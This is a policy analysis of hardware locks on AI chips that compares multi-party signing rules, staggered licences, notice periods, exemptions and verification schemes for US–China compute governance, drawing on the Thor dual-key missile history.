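Under a 2-of-2 chip rule, a data centre runs only if both governments sign, so either government can take the dangerous step of shutting it down by refusing. Dual-key missiles also required two consents, but those consents were needed for the launch, so one government's refusal kept the missile on the ground.

A stop command that needed two signatures would be closer to the Thor system, because chips would keep running unless both parties signed. But if the only signatories were the United States and China, neither could disable the other's chips without the other's consent. Adding a third signatory would solve that problem, though the chips' owner could still block the command before it reached them.

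The history of the Thors also suggests how shared control can weaken. Planners first intended to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have left the Thors 24 to 57 hours from readiness, but British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A decision in May 1960 to keep the warheads on the missiles cut the time to 15 minutes. According to a complaint in an American memorandum, possession of one firing key was then the only real control the United States had left. Governments that wanted their military data centres always ready might similarly press for licences that computers sign automatically, which would give officials less chance to refuse.

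Also in 1960, a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault, but another officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm their missiles during a crisis. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American serviceman took part in a launch. A chip owner would have an even greater advantage, because its rival would have nobody in the building.

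In addition to the keys, Britain and the United States agreed on how they would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a study of the 1958 Murphy–Dean Agreement. Successive presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed the procedure. Two rivals sharing control of chips would need a similar procedure, and they would start with much less trust.

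### What a third signatory changes

Suppose that during the Taiwan blockade, a 2-of-3 rule keeps chips running only if two of the three signatories sign their licences, and Washington stops signing for Chinese chips. Beijing still signs for its own chips, so they stop only if the third signatory also refuses, and Washington can no longer strike first without a partner.

A third signatory also makes accidental shutdowns much rarer. Suppose each signatory's approval fails to arrive on one day in 500, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-2 rule, chips would stop on about one day in 250. Under a 2-of-3 rule, they would stop only if two approvals failed on the same day, which would happen about once in 83,000 days, or more than two centuries. A fault in the chips could still stop them even if every signatory had approved.

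But two of the three signatories can combine against the other. If the third signatory sides with Washington, the two can refuse licences for Chinese chips and keep signing licences for American ones. Beijing can't stop the American chips by refusing to sign, because they need only two signatures.

If the third signatory sided with Washington, the United States would gain the 40 units from the earlier peacetime example without risking the 100 it would lose if Beijing disabled American chips. A 2-of-3 rule makes a first strike harder to arrange, but a government that arranges one no longer has to fear retaliation through the locks.

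Both rivals would have good reason to seek the third signatory's support in a crisis. If Washington had that support today but expected to lose it next week, it would be tempted to disable its rival's chips while it still could. Fear of losing a partner could then replace fear of being second as a reason to strike first.

Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger when two of three blocs can make demands of the third. Under a majority rule, states could agree to slow a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or force a leading AI developer to share its technology. They add that some governments might welcome this as a way to stop any one state from becoming too powerful, if they were unsure which state that would be. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules.

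Unequal votes could give major states that power even in an arrangement with more members. Suppose the United States and China have two votes each, a third signatory has one, and a licence needs four of the five votes. The United States and China must then both sign every licence, so either can disable the other's chips, and the third signatory's vote never makes a difference.

### Changing rules and extending them

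Aarne and Petrie's preferred design separates the power to change the rules from the power to keep the chips running. Every signatory must approve a new update, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

Suppose there are three signatories and the current update expires in March. Washington proposes a cap on training runs, and Beijing refuses to sign the new rules. If two of the three sign an extension, everyone's chips keep running under the old rules, and Beijing has blocked the change without shutting anything down. All the chips would lock only if two signatories refused the extension.

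A 2-of-3 rule for updates protects chips only from shutting down when an update expires. If Chinese chips also need a daily licence signed by Washington, Washington can still disable them the next day by withholding its signature. To prevent this, the licences would also need a 2-of-3 rule.

Requiring every signatory to approve a new rule prevents one group from using the rules for its own political ends. It also lets the signatory least worried about a risk decide whether anyone must guard against it. Adding signatories makes this problem worse and slows down decisions. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for a change to the whole system than for a small adjustment within agreed limits.

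An update could also change who signs and how many signatures the chips require. David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, considers this essential. In *flexHEG* (2025), he proposes a "quorum to change the quorum", so that control could begin with one or a few states and spread to others without new hardware. But if two of three signatories could rewrite the list, they could remove the third and then act without its consent. Changing the list must therefore be at least as hard as any other decision. Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to permanently rule out some future changes, and it might be good to use this to ban expelling members.

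If one signature is enough to extend old rules, a signatory can cheat. Suppose all three signatories discover a new danger and approve stricter rules. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie point out that the chips there could not detect that the new update existed.

They offer three remedies, which states could combine. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension. With three signatories, a 2-of-3 rule means that a cheat needs an accomplice, but also that two signatories can hold everyone's chips hostage by refusing an extension. Under a 1-of-3 rule, all three would have to refuse. As with licences, requiring more signatures makes secret extensions harder but hostage-taking easier.

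Another remedy is remote attestation, in which each chip sends signed proof of the update it is running. The chips would also block any return to an older update. This should expose cheating in known data centres, but it would not cover chips that a government falsely claimed to have lost.

The most ambitious remedy is to keep each signatory's key inside a secure device that records what it signs. The device would number every update and extension, and would refuse to sign two that conflicted. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Backup keys would be a problem, because a state with a copy outside the device could sign whatever it liked. Aarne and Petrie note that proving a signatory did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that held its key, so Petrie's advice to keep several backups makes that proof harder.

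### The case for a veto

Some proposals deliberately give every signatory a veto. Aarne and Petrie argue that the consent of all the major powers should be required because AI research could affect all of humanity, perhaps catastrophically.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a narrower version in which the chips for a large training run would start only after all parties had signed their approval. He compares this to "distributing a veto". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens it to permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. It suggests that only extreme circumstances might justify such control, because each veto holder could gain enormous power over technical progress.

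A veto over new training runs would be much less dangerous in a crisis than a veto over chips that are already working. If Beijing refused to approve an American run, Washington would lose only a model it did not yet have, and the refusal would do little to help Beijing win a battle that week. This veto is closer to the arrangement for the Thor missiles, since a run could not start unless both governments consented.

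The chips would have to distinguish a frontier training run from other work. This is easier if the veto covers only separate research chips, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. The signatories would also need to know enough about a proposed run to judge it, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that some of those details could be sensitive. Washington might prefer not to ask for Beijing's approval if it had to reveal a new training method to get it.

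Ansari rates this kind of control as speculative, the lowest of four grades of technical readiness, and says that no prototype exists. One open question is what to do when a signatory does not respond. If silence counted as consent, the chip would need to receive any objection before it started, and its owner could block the message. Counting silence as refusal would be more secure, but a broken computer in one capital could then hold up research in every other. States could name a deputy to sign for a signatory that did not answer, but they would have to agree on when the deputy could step in.

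### Who could hold the third key

A 2-of-3 rule needs a third signatory that both Washington and Beijing trust. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust to enforce rules on AI. They propose flexHEG partly so that hardware can take the place of such a body. But if the hardware takes instructions from a group of signatories, states still have to decide who belongs to it.

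The United Nations is an obvious candidate, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that American and Chinese policy statements disagree about its role in governing AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider having a treaty body issue licences. They also suggest an international agency to oversee the chip supply chain, modelled on those that monitor nuclear materials and chemical weapons. Those agencies can inspect a facility and report their findings, but they cannot shut it down from abroad. Giving a new agency a signing key would go much further, and the rivals would probably fight over who ran the agency.

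A group of smaller states might be harder for either rival to control. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting such states act as one collective signatory, mainly to give them a reason to join. The group could use its own threshold signature. For example, five states could share the third key, with any three able to sign. Washington would then have to persuade three states to refuse in order to block the group's signature. If it had a 20 per cent chance of persuading each state, and they decided independently, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of persuading at least three. But the same threat of tariffs might sway several states at once, which would make that chance higher.

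The third signatory would also need rules for when to refuse. If it signed every request automatically, Washington and Beijing could each get a second signature, and the lock would restrain neither government. If it could refuse for any reason, both would try to influence its decisions. A treaty could require it to sign unless inspectors found a specific violation, such as a banned training run. It would then need inspectors whom both governments would admit, and enough independence to act on their findings.

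Under a 2-of-3 rule, the third signatory's key would be an attractive target for spies. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, partly because a thief who steals one key cannot issue licences. But Washington and Beijing would each already hold a key, so either would need to steal only one more. The third signatory's key might be easier to steal than the rival's, and with it either government could license its own chips even if both other signatories refused.

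## Limits on how fast and how far chips can be disabled

The United States and China may never find a third signatory they both trust. They could still agree on locks that stop chips slowly, or stop only some of them, so that neither country would gain much by withholding its signature first. But such locks would be slower or weaker against a country that was breaking the rules.

### Spreading out the expiry dates

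If every licence lasted 90 days and the signatories spread the expiry dates evenly, about one chip in 90 would need a new licence each day. If Washington then stopped signing licences for Chinese chips, about 11 per cent of them would stop working within ten days and half within 45. If the licences all expired on the same date, Washington could stop signing the day before, and all the chips would stop working the next day.

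Spreading out the licence renewal dates removes most of the reward for going first. If Beijing stops signing licences a day after Washington, the share of chips that have stopped is only about 1.1 percentage points higher in China than in America. In the original Taiwan scenario, that gap was 100 points for a week. Beijing also has time to investigate before it retaliates, because each extra day widens the gap by only another 1.1 points. A fault that blocked every licence for a day would stop only the chips due for renewal that day, so the White House would be unlikely to mistake it for a Chinese first strike.

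The drawback is that a violator keeps most of its chips for weeks and could put the forbidden work on those with the latest expiry dates. A training run that needed half the country's chips could then continue for 45 days if those chips were in the right buildings.

Petrie's main design staggers the times at which chips need new licences. A power cut would undo this, because every chip at the site would lose its allowance and need a new licence at once. The new licences would also expire together unless the authority signed them for different lengths of time.

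Updates are harder to stagger than licences, because chips with different expiry dates would run under different rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might quietly delay installing a stricter update until its rivals had installed theirs, and then be the only one still able to break the new rules. Staggered updates would make such delays normal. It may be better to stagger the licences but update the rules on all chips on the same date.

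### Licences signed in advance

An authority could also give owners a reserve of licences to use if it stops signing. Whether it can do so depends on how chips distinguish new licences from old ones.

Petrie describes a version of the security block that has no random number generator and instead makes each one-time number from the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used. An authority that knows both can work out the next 30 numbers and sign 30 daily licences today. In the main design, nobody can sign a licence in advance because nobody knows its number until the block generates it.

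A reserve of licences would survive a power cut, because the owner can store the files on any disk. The owner would lose at most one day's allowance in a blackout and would then enter the next licence. A rival could therefore no longer disable the chips at once by refusing to sign more licences and then sabotaging the electricity supply.

The block's counter records each used licence by permanently altering a tiny connection, and about 2,000 of these connections are enough for daily licences over five years. Each change needs a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the source. An owner who did so could perhaps reuse the same licence repeatedly.

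Suppose both countries hold 30 daily licences for each of their chips. If Washington stops signing new licences for Chinese chips, and Beijing stops signing them for American chips a day later, Chinese chips run for another 30 days and American chips for one day longer. That gives diplomats a month to settle the dispute, but it also gives a government caught doing a banned training run a month to finish it with all its chips at full speed.

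Petrie's earlier firmware design lets the authority choose how many licences to hand out. The number should be large enough to spare owners trouble but small enough that the authority can still halt chips in an emergency. Rivals would find it hard to agree on that number, because Beijing may see a first strike in a halt that Washington calls an emergency measure. One compromise would be to give a large reserve of licences to ordinary data centres and a small reserve to the few that can train frontier models.

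### Warning before a refusal

A treaty could require a government to give some weeks' notice before it stops signing. Arms control treaties often require similar notice of withdrawal. START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, required six months.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an agreement that caps the size of training runs. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member could leave and resume its own development before the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

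Finke assumes that members cannot stop each other's chips. If they can, the target of a refusal also needs time to move its essential work elsewhere. That might take more than four months if someone has to manufacture replacement chips.

A notice clause is only a promise, and a government about to go to war might break it. A reserve of licences would make the promise much harder to break. If every chip always holds 30 days of licences, a rival's chips will keep running for 30 days even if the government stops signing new licences without warning.

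Notice removes the surprise from a first strike, but it could also start a crisis. Beijing might spend the 30 days trying to steal Washington's key or preparing to attack its data centres. Some treaties require a withdrawing state to explain which extraordinary events justify its decision. A similar rule for refusals would at least give the other side reasons to respond to, though it would not guarantee agreement. Finke points out that the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

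### A cap on the damage

Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips, so that someone who steals one key cannot license them all. Separate keys could also limit how many chips a rival can stop. If Beijing's signature were necessary for only 30 per cent of American chips, Beijing could not stop the other 70 per cent.

A cap makes a first strike less harmful, but not necessarily less tempting. In the small model of a crisis, the threshold for striking is a/b, the loss from going first divided by the loss from going second. A cap that reduces both losses by the same proportion leaves this threshold unchanged. Such a cap makes striking less tempting only if striking also brings the attacker some harm that the cap does not reduce, such as the political damage from breaking a treaty.

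Suppose that *b* is 10 and *a* is 4, of which 1 is a political cost. A 30 per cent cap reduces *b* to 3 and *a* to 0.3 × 3 + 1, or 1.9. The threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.63, so it takes considerably more fear to justify a strike.

The table shows how much of a country's computing power would have stopped by different times after its rival stopped signing. The arrangements are illustrative, and the chips run at full speed.

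| Arrangement | After 10 days | After 45 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expiry date, five days away | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Expiry dates spread over 90 days | 11 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Daily licences with 30 in reserve | 0 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Dates spread over 90 days, with a 30 per cent cap | 3 per cent | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |

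A violator could evade a cap by moving banned work to the chips that the rival cannot stop. The reduced-capacity licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe would be harder to evade. If every expired chip ran at 70 per cent of its normal speed, the country would still lose 30 per cent of its computing power, but a violator would have no faster chips to move to. However, a training run that normally takes 70 days would finish in 100, so a cap of this size would only delay a violation.

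### Exempting hospitals

A treaty could exempt the chips that run hospitals, power grids and other critical services. A shutdown would then look less like the start of a larger attack, but the threat of retaliation would also be weaker.

Even a small exemption could cover a lot of computing power. Exempting 5 per cent of American chips would protect computing power equal to more than a third of China's total. Beijing would want to know that nobody was training a frontier model on the exempt chips.

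*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a fairly simple safeguard in which engineers would connect, say, 128 chips to each other at high speed but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. A slow connection is enough for a model to answer written questions, because text takes up little space, but groups that train a large model together must constantly exchange much more data. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

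Hospitals might need faster connections than this, since scans contain far more data than text. The safeguard also wouldn't stop the air force from using a hospital's chips to run existing models, and Washington might be tempted to do this in a blockade. Using the exempt chips this way would make a first strike by Beijing less useful, but it would also take away the protection the treaty meant to give patients.

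### What an expired chip could still do

A fallback ruleset would protect certain kinds of work on every chip, so nobody would have to decide in advance which chips belong to hospitals. Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of permitted work:

- **Small clusters.** A chip could run anything if it confirmed that it belonged to a small group with a slow outside connection.
- **Approved workloads.** Authorities could sign specific programs as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Chips would always run these, even in large clusters.

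If authorities approved most of the popular models, many chips that serve the public might never need a licence. Their owners would apply for one only to develop new AI. A government that stopped signing licences could interrupt its rival's research without shutting down the rival's hospitals or cyber defence. Striking first would lose much of its military advantage but would still threaten research.

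Early versions would probably have to omit the fallback, as Aarne and Petrie expect, partly because nobody could reliably fix flaws in it. Signatories can force an owner to install an ordinary update by letting the old one expire, but this doesn't work for the fallback, which the chip uses after everything else has expired. An owner who found a loophole in the fallback could deliberately let the licence lapse and exploit it indefinitely.

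The chip would also have to recognise permitted work on its own. Petrie and Aarne consider classifying programs automatically by their power consumption, memory use and communication between chips. Such a system would sometimes block permitted work. An openly hostile owner could also keep changing a forbidden program until the chip accepted it. Keeping the tests secret would make this harder, but rivals would be reluctant to trust a mechanism whose rules they could not inspect.

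Permitted clusters and approved models could both become more dangerous over time. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so permitted clusters would have to be small and their outside connections very slow. Authorities may also permanently approve a model before researchers discover that it is dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie think that if engineers solved these problems, states with this fallback might no longer need a separate way to extend expiring updates, and might accept a k-of-n rule that gave them no veto. But they doubt that major states would accept losing frontier research indefinitely.

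### Rules that can only loosen

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to make updates that never expire and never require owners to install new ones. Owners would then install an update only if it allowed them to do something they wanted.

If the chips also needed no licences, no government could disable them by withholding its signature. A refusal would leave the current rules in place, so no government would gain by refusing first. Beijing could still bargain by declining to approve a new use, but it could not revoke permission it had already given, even in retaliation.

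This greatly weakens enforcement, because signatories could neither add restrictions when they discovered a new danger nor force owners to fix a security flaw. They might still persuade some owners to install updates, for example if research chips were set up not to share advanced models with any chip that lacked a later update.

A ratchet would therefore have to start with strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI accident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure how large it is. Governments pause frontier research, and new chips block all large computations except those on an approved list. Data centres first use these chips to run approved models. As the list grows, research moves onto them too.

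At first, these rules would not cover almost all existing chips, so the plan depends on governments enforcing the pause another way. Better algorithms might also make computations below the size limit dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that older, unlocked chips would create the same problem under any set of rules.

### Checking without the power to stop

Rivals could instead install processors that prove what their chips are doing but cannot stop the chips. If a country broke the agreed rules or refused to provide proof, the others would most likely respond by abandoning the rules too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

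This would remove the danger that a country would use the locks to strike first. If a network failure cut off Virginia during the Taiwan blockade, Beijing would miss a morning's reports, but the American chips would keep running.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in each data centre and a shared data centre, checked by both sides, that could examine sensitive work without revealing it. Until such technology is ready, Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could often take its place.

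Aarne and Petrie argue that verification alone may be more stable than rules enforced by locks on the chips. With verification alone, if Washington catches Beijing cheating, it can start racing immediately with its own unrestricted chips, so Beijing gains only a small lead. If locks enforced the rules, Beijing could gain a much larger lead by secretly bypassing them.

Responding at once helps only if there is still time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause AI development, and neither can stop the other's chips. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's level. After two years of pausing, it would take less than six months, because both countries have continued to add chips.

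The leader would therefore need more and more monitoring to catch the follower in time. With Gan's illustrative values, the monitoring is worth its cost until month 18.9. This cutoff comes earlier, at month 14.8, if the leader needs a month to restart its own programme, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. A 30-day reserve of licences would probably weaken an agreement based on locks in a similar way, because the response to cheating would also come a month late.

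A chance of detection high enough to deter cheating can still be too low to stop it reliably. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is just enough to make cheating unattractive, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that AI rules must prevent violations because punishment after a catastrophe would come too late. They add that inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to make enough uranium for a bomb, but have no comparable science for predicting advances in AI.

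An agreement based only on verification could also collapse suddenly. Both countries would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for the dangerous training methods they had promised to avoid. Aarne and Petrie call this problem a "compute overhang". Enforced rules would slow the race that followed. Fear of such a race might discourage governments from breaking the agreement, but the race would also make a breakdown more dangerous.

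Aarne and Petrie accept that enforced rules would be safer if breaking them for a few hours could give a country a decisive advantage. They did not find such an advantage particularly plausible in April 2025, but AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Switching off some chips would reduce the overhang. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors monitor chips in known buildings. If they cannot establish what some chips are doing, those chips are switched off and the inspectors check that they stay off. A rival could not use this arrangement for a remote first strike as long as the host country controlled the power. But the host could expel the inspectors and turn the chips back on.

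Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each country binds its own chips to agreed rules for a fixed time. The country cannot cancel this commitment early, and its rival cannot use the commitment to disable the chips. Suppose commitments last 90 days and both countries promise to renew them after 60. If Beijing misses a renewal, Washington has 30 days' warning before the Chinese chips are free of the rules. The two could also take turns binding small batches of chips, so neither had to commit all its chips at once. But if Beijing secretly escaped the rules, Washington might have to wait up to 90 days before it could use its own chips freely to respond.
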